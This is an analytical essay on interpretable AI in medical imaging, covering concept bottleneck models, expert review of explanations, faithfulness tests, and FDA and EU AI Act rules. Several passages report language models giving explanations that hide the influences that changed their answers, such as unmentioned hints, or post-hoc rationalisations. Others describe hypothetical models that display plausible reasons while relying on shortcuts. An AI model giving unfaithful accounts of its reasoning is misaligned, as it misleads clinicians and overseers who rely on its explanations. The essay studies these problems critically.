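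Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are necessarily less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

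Rudin's medical example is a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from a mobile machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this shortcut, but that even an after-the-fact explanation would have done so. The example therefore supports inspecting models more than it supports replacing them with interpretable ones.

The argument also applies only partly to medical images. Its strongest evidence comes from tabular data whose columns already have meanings. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can add "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. In a concept bottleneck model, the function f, which turns concept scores into a diagnosis, can be as transparent as the three rules about arrests, but the function g, which turns pixels into "spiculated: 0.9", is still a deep network. A clinician can check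 g's output against the image, one case at a time, but can't follow how g produced it. If f receives more than the scores, as in ConceptM3oE, clinicians can't inspect how it reaches the diagnosis either.

### Correcting concepts on knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues provided experimental evidence for this view in 2020. Their knee data, 36,369 data points, came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people at risk of the disease. For each X-ray, radiologists had recorded ten concepts and an overall severity grade on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which the researchers reduced to four levels. One version of the bottleneck model matched the ordinary network's accuracy with only about a quarter of the training data.

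The experiment also supported building the concepts in from the start. When Koh and colleagues instead estimated the ten concepts from an ordinary network after training, the estimates correlated with the radiologists' values at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck model.

Supporters most often cite a result about correction. Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept values with the recorded ones, starting with the most useful. Replacing two cut the average error on the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but write that proving this would take more careful human studies. No radiologist took part in this test. A program looked up the recorded values, most of which came from a single radiologist's reading.

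Corrections did not always help. In a version trained with too much weight on the grade and too little on the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. A version that learned to predict the grade from the recorded concepts was slightly less accurate before any correction but the most accurate after all ten concepts were corrected. Koh and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy on concepts and on the final grade isn't enough to predict how well it will respond to corrections, so that response has to be tested separately.

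Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model against shortcuts. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against one type of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 63% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48–50%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so the background is a weaker clue to the concept than to the species. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and test. It is still the closest their paper comes to a remedy for the "portable" problem.

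Knee grading suits this approach because radiologists assign the Kellgren-Lawrence grade by looking at joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, so the concepts come close to defining the grade. This is not true of ependymoma, where the neuropathologist relied partly on a growth pattern that was missing from the concept list.

Results from a later knee grader suggest that, even here, clinicians can rely on some parts of a model but not others. In a test reported in *Knee-xRAI* (2026), the developers withheld the evidence about joint space. Recall, the share of true cases that the model identifies, fell from 88% to 0% for the severest grade and from 76% to 19% for the next one down. This is good evidence that the grade depends on joint space, the finding that clinicians consider most important. The system was much worse at grading bone spurs. On 75 test images per site, its agreement with the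 human labels averaged a kappa of 0.38 across four sites in the knee, and was 0.10, close to chance, at the outer end of the thigh bone.

### Concepts in a radiologist's words

Koh and colleagues had labels for every concept because an existing study had already collected them. Most hospitals have no such labels, so later developers needed concepts that were easier to obtain but that clinicians would still recognise. One approach was to ask a radiologist to list the concepts and then take the labels from written reports.

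In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) describe an early version of a model they later named ClinicXAI. A consultant radiologist read 100 reports and highlighted the phrases that would matter when diagnosing by eye, which gave 28 concepts. Software then searched all 2,374 reports for those phrases, skipping negative mentions such as "no nodule". The first model's top-scoring concept matched the report in only 27.3% of cases. After the radiologist merged the 28 concepts into six groups, among them "mass", "nodule" and "unremarkable", the figure rose to 97.1%. The F1 score for detecting cancer, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.757 to 0.942. An ordinary network scored 0.780.

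The improvement came partly from the radiologist's knowledge of which phrases mean the same thing. But choosing from six options is also easier than choosing from 28, and half of the scans were healthy, so a model that always answered "unremarkable" would presumably have matched about half of the reports. One of the original 28 concepts was "lung cancer", which is the diagnosis itself.

XpertXAI extends the method to six categories: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, collapsed lung, fluid around the lung and enlarged heart. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) report that a consultant radiologist needed about 20 minutes to supply the 17 concepts. They trained and tested the model on 35,893 X-rays with reports. The model is a strict bottleneck whose f is a decision tree, and its explanation for each X-ray is the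 two highest-scoring concepts.

On the diagnosis, XpertXAI had an F1 score of 0.866, compared with 0.740 for an ordinary network and 0.792 for XCBs, a method that finds concepts in the reports without an expert. The exact figures need some caution, because the ordinary network's F1 score is above the midpoint of its precision and recall, which is 0.643. That can't happen if all three measures are averaged over categories in the same way, so the researchers may have averaged them differently. XpertXAI also had higher precision and recall than both other methods, so the ranking probably stands.

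A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored six explanation methods on 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (fully irrelevant clinically) to 3 (fully relevant). Three of the methods mark influential regions of the image, as a heat map does, and most of their explanations scored 0. They often highlighted clear areas of lung or places outside the lungs. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on the cancer cases but scored lower on healthy scans, where it tended to list findings that weren't there. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy scan and on most cancer cases. The radiologist's only criticism was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

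Concepts from an expert clearly did better in this comparison, though Rafferty and colleagues call their set of X-rays small. It is less clear how independent the judge was. The researchers don't state whether the radiologist who supplied the concepts also scored the explanations, but they use the phrase "our expert radiologist" for both roles. If one person did both, they were scoring a list written in their own words. The researchers also don't mention hiding which method produced each explanation, which would have been hard to do with heat maps and word lists side by side.

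The comparison with heat maps also mixes the quality of the explanations with the behaviour of the models they explain. The heat maps explained the ordinary network, not XpertXAI, so one that pointed outside the lungs could be faithful to that network and still deserve a 0 for clinical relevance. Some of XpertXAI's concepts are almost certain to be relevant when the diagnosis is right. The only concept for a healthy scan is "unremarkable", and the only one for cardiomegaly, the medical term for an enlarged heart, is "enlarged heart".

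A more easily fixed problem with the explanations is that the two highest-scoring concepts aren't necessarily the ones that decided the case. A decision tree's output can depend on the absence of a finding, or on a finding that ranks fifth. Since people can read a small decision tree, the developers could show the path each X-ray took through it, which is f's actual computation.

### Written rationales for skin lesions

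A list of 28 concept scores is a lot to check. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, and *NeRD* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) starts from the same concern. The method trains an image-reading language model to write a short rationale of about six findings, followed by a diagnosis.

The method starts from images that people have already annotated with concepts and a diagnosis. A program learns logical rules that combine two concepts, such as "this finding and not that one", and assigns each rule to a diagnosis. For each training image, it selects the rules for the correct diagnosis that the annotations satisfy, merges them, and drops any part that isn't true of the patient. For example, "exudate or erythema" (fluid or redness) becomes "erythema" if the annotations record only redness. A template turns the result into text that lists the findings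 present, the relevant findings absent, and the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues then train the language model to produce such texts from images alone.

Five dermatology-trained experts rated the rationales, three of them for the melanoma dataset Derm7pt and two for Fitzpatrick17k, where the task is to tell benign from malignant. Each expert received eight training cases, with four rationales per case in shuffled order and without the image. One rationale came from NeRD and another from WISE, an earlier method that picks the concepts that best separate the classes. A third listed every annotated concept, and the fourth was NeRD's with one or two concepts removed at random. The experts guessed the diagnosis from the text on a five-point scale. A correct guess earned 2 points if confident and 1 if tentative, a wrong guess lost the same amount, and "uncertain" scored 0.

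| Rationale | Derm7pt, mean score (3 experts) | Fitzpatrick17k, mean score (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| NeRD | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| WISE | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Every annotated concept | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| NeRD with 1–2 concepts removed | 0.83 | 0.31 |

NeRD came first on both datasets, but the margins look smaller as totals. On Fitzpatrick17k, two experts each rated eight cases, giving 16 ratings per method, so the means correspond to 15 points for NeRD and 13 for the full list. One expert changing one rating from "uncertain" to "very likely" would account for the difference. NeRD's lead over WISE on the same dataset is larger, at 15 points to 4.

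The bigger limitation is that the experts never saw anything the trained model wrote. Yang and colleagues drew the rationales from the training set, where NeRD builds them from human annotations and the correct diagnosis. It selected findings that pointed to that diagnosis, and the experts then worked out the diagnosis from those findings. The full list was at a disadvantage because it also included findings that pointed away from the diagnosis. The trained model's own statements are less reliable. According to the annotations, about 23% of the concepts it mentioned were wrong on Derm7pt and about 6% on Fitzpatrick17k.

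The study supports part of the view. A specialist could often reach the right diagnosis from a few well-chosen findings, without the image, and removing one or two findings at random made this harder. So the vocabulary is diagnostically meaningful to specialists, and Yang and colleagues accurately describe their result as confirming "clinical plausibility".

Their other experiment did use the trained model. On the 395 test images of Derm7pt, they took the cases in which the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong, replaced the wrong concepts with the annotated ones, and had the model diagnose again. They did the same with a plain concept bottleneck model. They report the results as accuracy, which rose from 80.76% to 85.82% for NeRD and from 78.99% to 83.04% for the bottleneck. Converted into cases, the results are:

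| | NeRD | Plain bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses with a concept error | 73 | 82 |
| Corrected concepts per case | 2.26 | 6.56 |
| Diagnoses repaired | 20 | 16 |
| Diagnoses still wrong | 53 | 66 |

Supporters are encouraged that NeRD needed only about eight corrections for each repaired diagnosis, compared with about 34 for the bottleneck. A busy dermatologist might make two corrections to a short paragraph but is unlikely to make six or seven to a list of 28. The 20 repairs also suggest that the text has some influence on the diagnosis.

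But NeRD still gave the wrong diagnosis in 53 of 73 cases after every wrong concept in its rationale was corrected. The plain bottleneck did worse, even though f had the correct value for all 28 concepts. It had no other information about the image, so either the concepts aren't enough to determine whether a lesion is melanoma, or f had learned to combine them badly. Either way, a dermatologist could check every finding, correct every mistake and still get the wrong diagnosis from the model about 80% of the time in this group.

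Even the 20 repairs may overstate the method's benefit. The task has two possible answers, and Yang and colleagues intervened only where the first answer was wrong, so any change of answer counted as a repair. They report no control in which the language model answered again with its rationale uncorrected, which would have shown how often its answer changed anyway. A dermatologist wouldn't know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, and would sometimes correct concepts in cases the model had got right. Koh and colleagues' knee experiment is stronger on this point because it replaced concepts across the whole test set. In Yang and colleagues' study, as in the knee experiment, the corrections came from the dataset's annotations and not from a clinician, although they call it an "expert-in-the-loop study".

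### Independent review in US and EU law

US law contains its own version of the idea that a professional can check a program's reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current, non-binding guidance on which programs qualify. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the text, dates it to 29 January 2026, three weeks after a version that it replaced. To qualify, a program has to meet all four of these criteria:

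1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the program.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the program's purpose, inputs, method, data and validation results. It also recommends that the program give the professional relevant information about the patient, including anything missing or unexpected. The FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the program applied its logic to the patient, which is what a reasoning trace offers. But it doesn't recommend, for this criterion, testing whether the program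 used the logic it displays.

Programs for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth in its 2026 revision. The FDA reasons that time pressure will increase automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much.

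Concept-based imaging models fail the first criterion. The FDA counts X-rays, ultrasound scans, pathology slides and dermatology images as medical images, and it counts identifying abnormal structures in them as analysis. Such a model is therefore a device even if its explanations are clear enough to meet the fourth criterion.

Two examples in the guidance separate the two halves of a bottleneck model almost exactly. In the first, a program uses a radiologist's findings to draft a report with a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, and a professional reviews and finalises it. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements on that program. In the second, the program also analyses the image to generate the findings, and the FDA will regulate it. In the notation used earlier, f, which a clinician could work through on paper, might escape regulation on its own, but f(g(x)),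 which includes a network's analysis of the image, can't. Even f might not be exempt if its weights came from training data, because the FDA expects the diagnostic recommendation to rest on well-understood and accepted sources.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias and overriding its output. Neither article requires concept-based explanations or any other particular kind, and the duties don't yet apply to medical devices, so Rafferty and colleagues went too far when they wrote in 2024 that explainable AI had become a legal requirement under the Act.

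They were due to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, on 2 August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this by a year, to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law's publication to 24 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) includes the new application date in a timeline updated this October, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this date covers most AI-enabled medical devices.

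The European Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from much of the Act, but Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports. The debate may continue, because the Commission has also proposed revising the medical device rules to make them the primary framework for such products. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects that revision to become the main forum for the question. Most of the technical standards that would help developers show compliance are unfinished. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so developers have no official measure yet of how transparent a concept-based model must be.

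## The view that a specialist's agreement does not show how the model reached its answer

US guidance on decision-support software assumes that professionals who can understand the basis for a recommendation can judge the recommendation for themselves. Critics of expert review accept that a specialist can tell whether the stated basis is medically sound, but they argue that this does not show whether the model used it.

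In the best-known version of this argument, Jacovi and Goldberg say that human judgement of an explanation measures only how plausible it is. Asking more radiologists doesn't help, because none of them can see the model's computation, so nobody can check their judgements against it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using expert-marked answers to measure faithfulness. When radiologists outline the important part of an image, they record what a model should use. A faithful explanation of a mistaken diagnosis should differ from that outline. Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a program that reads text and highlights random content words when its answer is right, but random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights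 have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

Building the explanation into the model doesn't necessarily show how it reached its answer either. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), examined a two-part design that resembles a concept bottleneck. The first part selects words from a text, and the second makes a prediction from those words alone. The first part could settle on an answer itself and pass it on in code, for instance by selecting words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for the other. Many researchers nonetheless call the selected words a faithful explanation because the second part has no other input.

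To test whether the positions of the selected words could reveal a model's answer, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate classifier only those positions, without the words. On film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier predicted one model's answer 69% of the time and another's 54%. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models used the positions as a code, but the design doesn't prevent it. They also describe a "dominant selector", which makes its decision from one passage and then displays a different passage that will lead the second part of the model to the same answer.

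### A model that looks up its reasons

The problem in the earlier example, where a classifier relied on background text while a second program listed convincing findings, can be harder to catch. Suppose a hospital scans its most suspicious breast lumps on one machine, which leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. A network learns to diagnose cancer whenever it detects the mark. A second program then looks up the textbook findings for the network's diagnosis, listing "spiculated margin, hypoechoic" for cancer and "smooth margin, oval shape" for a benign lump.

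When this look-up model catches a cancer, a radiologist can object only if a listed finding isn't in the image. For example, the model would wrongly describe cancers with smooth margins. A slightly better version uses a separate network to detect findings and lists only the textbook findings that this network confirms. If the detector is good, this version passes every kind of expert review on the cases it diagnoses correctly, even though its diagnosis still depends entirely on the scanner mark.

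Such a model can arise unintentionally. In a side-by-side model, the part that makes the diagnosis can learn a shortcut during training while the concept scores remain accurate.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the value of a passed review. Let F stand for "the traces are faithful" and M for "the traces are merely plausible". Then

P(F | pass) = P(pass | F) × P(F) / [P(pass | F) × P(F) + P(pass | M) × P(M)].

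Suppose that, before the review, someone thinks a model is equally likely to be faithful or merely plausible. A faithful model passes expert review 95% of the time, and a merely plausible one passes 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but they fit the look-up model, which a reviewer would find hard to fail. After a pass, the probability that the model is faithful is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or 51%, only one percentage point higher than before. If 90% of faithful models but only 10% of merely plausible ones passed, a pass would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

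The value of a pass depends on the ratio of the pass rate for faithful models to the pass rate for merely plausible ones, which is 1.06 for the expert review and 9 for the better test. The ratio could fall below 1, because a faithful trace has to include whatever the model used, however odd or weak, while a trace that only has to be convincing can omit awkward evidence. If merely plausible models passed 98% of the time and faithful ones 90%, a pass would lower the probability of faithfulness to 48%.

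Even odds are also a simplification. Someone might reasonably start well above 50% if they know that the model is a strict bottleneck, or well below if they know that a language model wrote the trace afterwards. In both cases the confidence comes from knowing the design, and a review with nearly equal pass rates adds little to it.

### MedCBR: the diagnosis first, the explanation second

MedCBR, the side-by-side breast imaging model that Harmanani and colleagues published in March 2026, shows how this works in a real system. With h(x) for the image features, s for the concept scores, G for the text of the BI-RADS guideline and E for the explanation, the design is

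ŷ = q(h(x)), s = g(h(x)), E = R(ŷ, s, G).

The concept scores don't appear in the formula for the diagnosis ŷ. The prompt for the language model R includes instructions to explain the concepts "assuming the diagnosis is correct" and to assess whether each concept agrees with the diagnosis, so R can point out a conflict.

In one published mammogram example, the classifier correctly predicted a benign lesion despite several suspicious concepts, and the language model's text explained how such findings could be compatible with low risk. In another, the classifier wrongly predicted cancer, and the text explained that a regular shape, normally a benign sign, did not remove the risk. A radiologist could accept either explanation, but neither could have influenced the diagnosis, because the classifier had already made it. The language model does sometimes reject a classification. In a test on bird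 photographs, it rejected the classification "House Wren" for a photograph of a Winter Wren because the detected hooked bill and red underparts contradicted the field guide.

For the 20-case review described earlier, an investigator drew the cases at random, which gives a fairer sample than four hand-picked slides. The radiologist's three scores work as follows:

- Interpretation is the share of the listed concepts that the text interprets correctly. A model that lists one easy concept can get full marks.
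- Integration grades, from 0 to 1, how coherently the text combines the concepts.
- Assignment gives 1 for the right BI-RADS category under the guideline. It gives 0.8 for an unreasonable category that is still on the right side of the line between benign and malignant.

Harmanani and colleagues report that the radiologist reviewed the predicted concepts, the written reasoning and the final diagnosis. They don't mention the images. If the radiologist worked without them, the scores measure whether the text follows from the listed findings, not whether those findings were present.

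The table gives the results in per cent, with ultrasound first and mammography second. MedGemma is Google's medical model for images and text, and Llama 3.2 is a general-purpose model from Meta. "CLIP + Qwen3" is a system like MedCBR, but its language model doesn't receive the guideline.

| System | Cancers detected | Benign lesions recognised | Interpretation | Integration | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
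| Llama 3.2-11B | 33 / 0 | 70 / 58 | 17.5 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 30 / 42 | 0 / 53 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 95 | 98 / 90 |
| MedGemma-4B | 35 / 45 | 85 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| CLIP + Qwen3-8B | 82.5 / 61.5 | 92.5 / 87.5 | 98.4 / 93.9 | 86.3 / 80 | 73 / 65 |
| MedCBR | 82.5 / 78.7 | 94.3 / 76 | 95.4 / 95.2 | 98.3 / 87.5 | 86 / 80 |

MedGemma's explanations scored almost perfectly on this rubric, yet it missed 65% of the cancers on ultrasound and 55% on mammograms. MedCBR scored lower than MedGemma on all six rubric results but detected roughly twice as many cancers, though it also raised more false alarms on mammograms. On ultrasound, MedCBR scored 12 points higher on integration and 13 points higher on assignment than the system without the guideline, but the two systems detected the same share of cancers.

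Harmanani and colleagues suggest that a model that interprets the image poorly may name whichever concepts give the simplest explanation, and so never has to reconcile conflicting signs. If they are right, a model loses marks for reporting real findings, and the pass rates could favour a model that is merely plausible. However, the table doesn't show that MedGemma's explanations were unfaithful. MedGemma may have misread the image as showing a smooth margin and based its diagnosis on that, in which case its explanation would be wrong about the image but faithful to how it reached its answer.

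Harmanani and colleagues also don't specify whether the detection rates in this table come from MedCBR's classifier or from the category that the language model assigned. The classifier seems more likely, because its balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) was 89.0% on ultrasound and 76.4% on mammograms in the main experiments, and the rates in the table average 88% and 77%. If so, the radiologist graded the language model's writing, but the detection rates measure the accuracy of a different network.

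A rubric based on guidelines may also be too easy for current language models. In November 2026, Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested ten systems on 319 questions about guideline recommendations in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, and every system answered at least 311 correctly. On scenarios built from real laboratory reports, the same systems earned only 18% to 45% of the available points. They averaged 77% for picking out the relevant information, but only 16.5% for matching it to evidence and 16% for making a recommendation. Zhao and colleagues caution that the formats differ, so difficulty alone may not explain the drop. Still, if nearly every model can recite the guideline, an explanation that follows it is little evidence of how the model handled the patient's case.

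### When one model writes both the answer and the reasons

MedCBR's language model explains a diagnosis made by another network. But when a single language model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning could in principle have produced the answer. Most medical studies of such reasoning have asked experts whether it is good.

In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) had language models diagnose rheumatoid arthritis from patient records at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. The best model was right about 95% of the time, but experts judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always diagnosed the disease would have been right for the 85% of the 160 patients who had it.

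The 68% figure for incorrect reasoning comes from experts' ratings of explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. Each model was tested in four set-ups. GPT-4o diagnosed nine or ten patients correctly in each, and the experts rated its reasoning fully correct for two to four. Gemini 2.0 Flash's reasoning was fully correct for one to four patients, or four to six if minor flaws are acceptable. The 68% probably counts minor flaws as incorrect, since the reasoning was fully correct in an average of 30% of cases across the eight set-ups.

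Evaluators' judgments also depend on what researchers ask them. Maharana reports in *Sara* (2025) that rheumatologists and medical interns found another arthritis system's explanations "actionable" in 92% of cases. An explanation can help a doctor decide what to do next even if its reasoning is flawed.

Neither result measures faithfulness. An expert who finds a major flaw can't tell whether the model reasoned badly and reported it accurately, or reached the diagnosis in some other way and explained it badly. When the ratings are good, researchers often fail to separate the quality of an explanation from its faithfulness. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians rated 12 pairs of traces for qualities such as coherence and usefulness, and the paper concludes that the new method's traces are also more "reliable". The review was stricter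 than most, because half the pairs came from cases that both methods misdiagnosed, but the ratings support only the claims about coherence and usefulness.

Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tried to compare traces without relying on a reader's impression. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each diagnosed 50 difficult published cases under three prompts, producing 750 traces. GPT-5.4 turned each trace into a graph linking findings to the diagnoses they supported or opposed. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs and found 98% of the links correct.

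A model's traces for similar cases resembled each other barely more than its traces for unrelated cases. Average similarity was 0.475 for similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones, while two graphs extracted from the same trace scored 0.825. If the model had a settled way of reasoning about, say, kidney disease, its traces for two similar kidney cases should have been more clearly alike. The structure of a trace also didn't show whether the answer was right. When two models both got a case right, their graphs had a similarity of 0.488, compared with 0.484 when both got it wrong.

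The measure is blunt because about 89% of the similarity score reflects the general form of the graphs and almost none reflects their clinical content. Patel had no traces from human doctors, so it is unclear how consistent an expert's would be. A model can also be consistent without being faithful. The look-up model would do very well on Patel's test because it gives the same reasons for every cancer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) lists consistency, accuracy and consensus among the misleading indicators of faithfulness in clinical language models.

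In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing faithfulness. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, and then chose an answer. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

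That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a question mentions fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung X-ray, a doctor would still diagnose pneumonia with any one of them removed. Afolabi and colleagues therefore treat 10% as a lower bound on the steps' influence. They also claim that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this is wrong, since overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points. Their claim compares the share of deletions that corrected wrong answers with the share that spoiled right ones, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct.

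In the hint experiment, the researchers added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A physician reading an explanation that omitted the hint would see medical reasons for the chosen option but not the line that had changed the answer.

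It is unknown whether physicians would have noticed something wrong. Five physicians rated the same models, but only on replies to 30 patients' questions from an online forum, with no hints involved. Afolabi and colleagues say these ratings assess "explanation faithfulness", but the physicians scored qualities such as logical consistency, medical accuracy and potential harm. The ratings therefore measured something closer to plausibility, although the study was designed to separate plausibility from faithfulness.

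Research on language models in general has produced similar results. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises two of the main studies. Turpin and colleagues (2023) steered models' answers with cues that the explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models also justified answers after the fact when given ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between commercial models. Researchers disagree about what such findings imply. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) has a sceptical title, but it cites a reply whose title asserts that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That claim is reasonable, because an explanation can omit one influence and still report others accurately. *A rubric landscape* recommends measuring faithfulness in a separate study that intervenes on the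 model, rather than by scoring the text.

### What a failed review can reveal

Supporters of expert review can accept most of this and still defend the practice, because a review can expose a fault even if it can't certify faithfulness. The invented pass rates support this defense. A faithful model fails 5% of the time and a merely plausible one 10%, so a failure lowers the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 33%, while a pass raises it only to 51%.

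Real reviews do catch faults. In the MedCBR comparison, Llama 3.2 scored close to zero on most rubric items and detected no cancers on mammograms. In the brain tumour review, the low score for mitotic activity revealed an error. It is also evidence against the suspicion that the model was simply looking up its reasons, because a model doing that would have listed high mitotic activity for a high-grade tumour.

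Larger studies also link weak reasoning to wrong answers. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), physicians rated how specific the models' reasoning was. MedGemma's reasoning on hospital cases averaged 4.1 to 4.3 when its answer was correct and 1.1 to 1.2 when it was wrong. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between diagnosis scores and reasoning scores across 3,033 answers from ten models. These results appear to conflict with the arthritis study and with MedGemma's near-perfect marks for explaining breast images it often misread.

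Differences in scoring probably explain much of the conflict. The breast rubric rewarded agreement with a guideline, while the dermatology ratings depended more on whether the model had identified the lesion's telling features. In the inpatient study, reasoning scored well only if it closely matched an expert panel's. Reasoning that leads to a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to closely match a panel's reasoning to the right one, so the scoring method itself produced some of the correlation. A doctor using the model on a new patient has no panel's reasoning to compare with the model's.

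Even taken at face value, the correlations show only that a diagnosis is more likely to be wrong when the reasoning given for it is unconvincing. In Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example, the highlights predicted errors perfectly without describing how the model reached its answers.

A failed review can also lead developers to repair the wrong thing. If specialists dislike MedCBR's explanations, its developers can rewrite the language model's prompt without changing the classifier's diagnoses. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that programs trained on human-written explanations learn to give plausible explanations, with no guarantee that these are faithful. Revising explanations until specialists approve makes it easier for a merely plausible model to pass, so the next approval is even weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

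Reviewing wrong diagnoses as well as right ones would help, but it would not always show how the model reached its answer. Suppose the scanner mark appears on an image of a harmless lump with a smooth margin. The simple look-up model displays "spiculated" and diagnoses cancer, and a radiologist who can see the image will object. But a strict bottleneck model that misread the margin would display the same finding and diagnosis. The radiologist would catch both errors but could not tell which model had relied on the margin. Setting "spiculated" to 0 would distinguish the models, because the bottleneck model's cancer probability would drop, as it did from 77% to 18% in the toy example, while the look-up model's would stay the same.

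## The view that performance should be tested and explanations set aside

A developer can find out whether a model relied on the margin by setting "spiculated" to 0 in an experiment. Some researchers think regulators and hospitals should worry less about that than about whether the model gives correct answers and helps patients. In their view, a model needs a thorough clinical test even if it comes with an explanation, and if it passes, it doesn't need an explanation as well.

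### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

This view starts from ordinary medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam write that scientists have competing explanations of how acetaminophen (paracetamol) works but know from many randomised trials that it is safe and effective. The passage is quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics. The three researchers want AI to be held to the same standard.

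Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed this was false. Oncologists had a plausible theory for treating advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, but the treatment harmed patients. In both cases, specialists had examined the reasoning and found it sound, as they do when they approve a reasoning trace.

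Advocates of testing add that doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often relies on experience that is hard to put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A program's error rate is at least easy to measure. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two programs because the other is easier to read, it accepts more missed diagnoses, so it needs evidence that the benefits of readability outweigh them.

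This argument applies both to built-in concepts and to explanations added later. In Harmanani and colleagues' breast ultrasound tests, for example, a bottleneck that forced the diagnosis through the concepts made the model slightly less accurate. A developer who chose the bottleneck would have to show that patients benefit from it. The argument is no reason to avoid a bottleneck that doesn't reduce accuracy, such as the one in Koh and colleagues' knee experiment.

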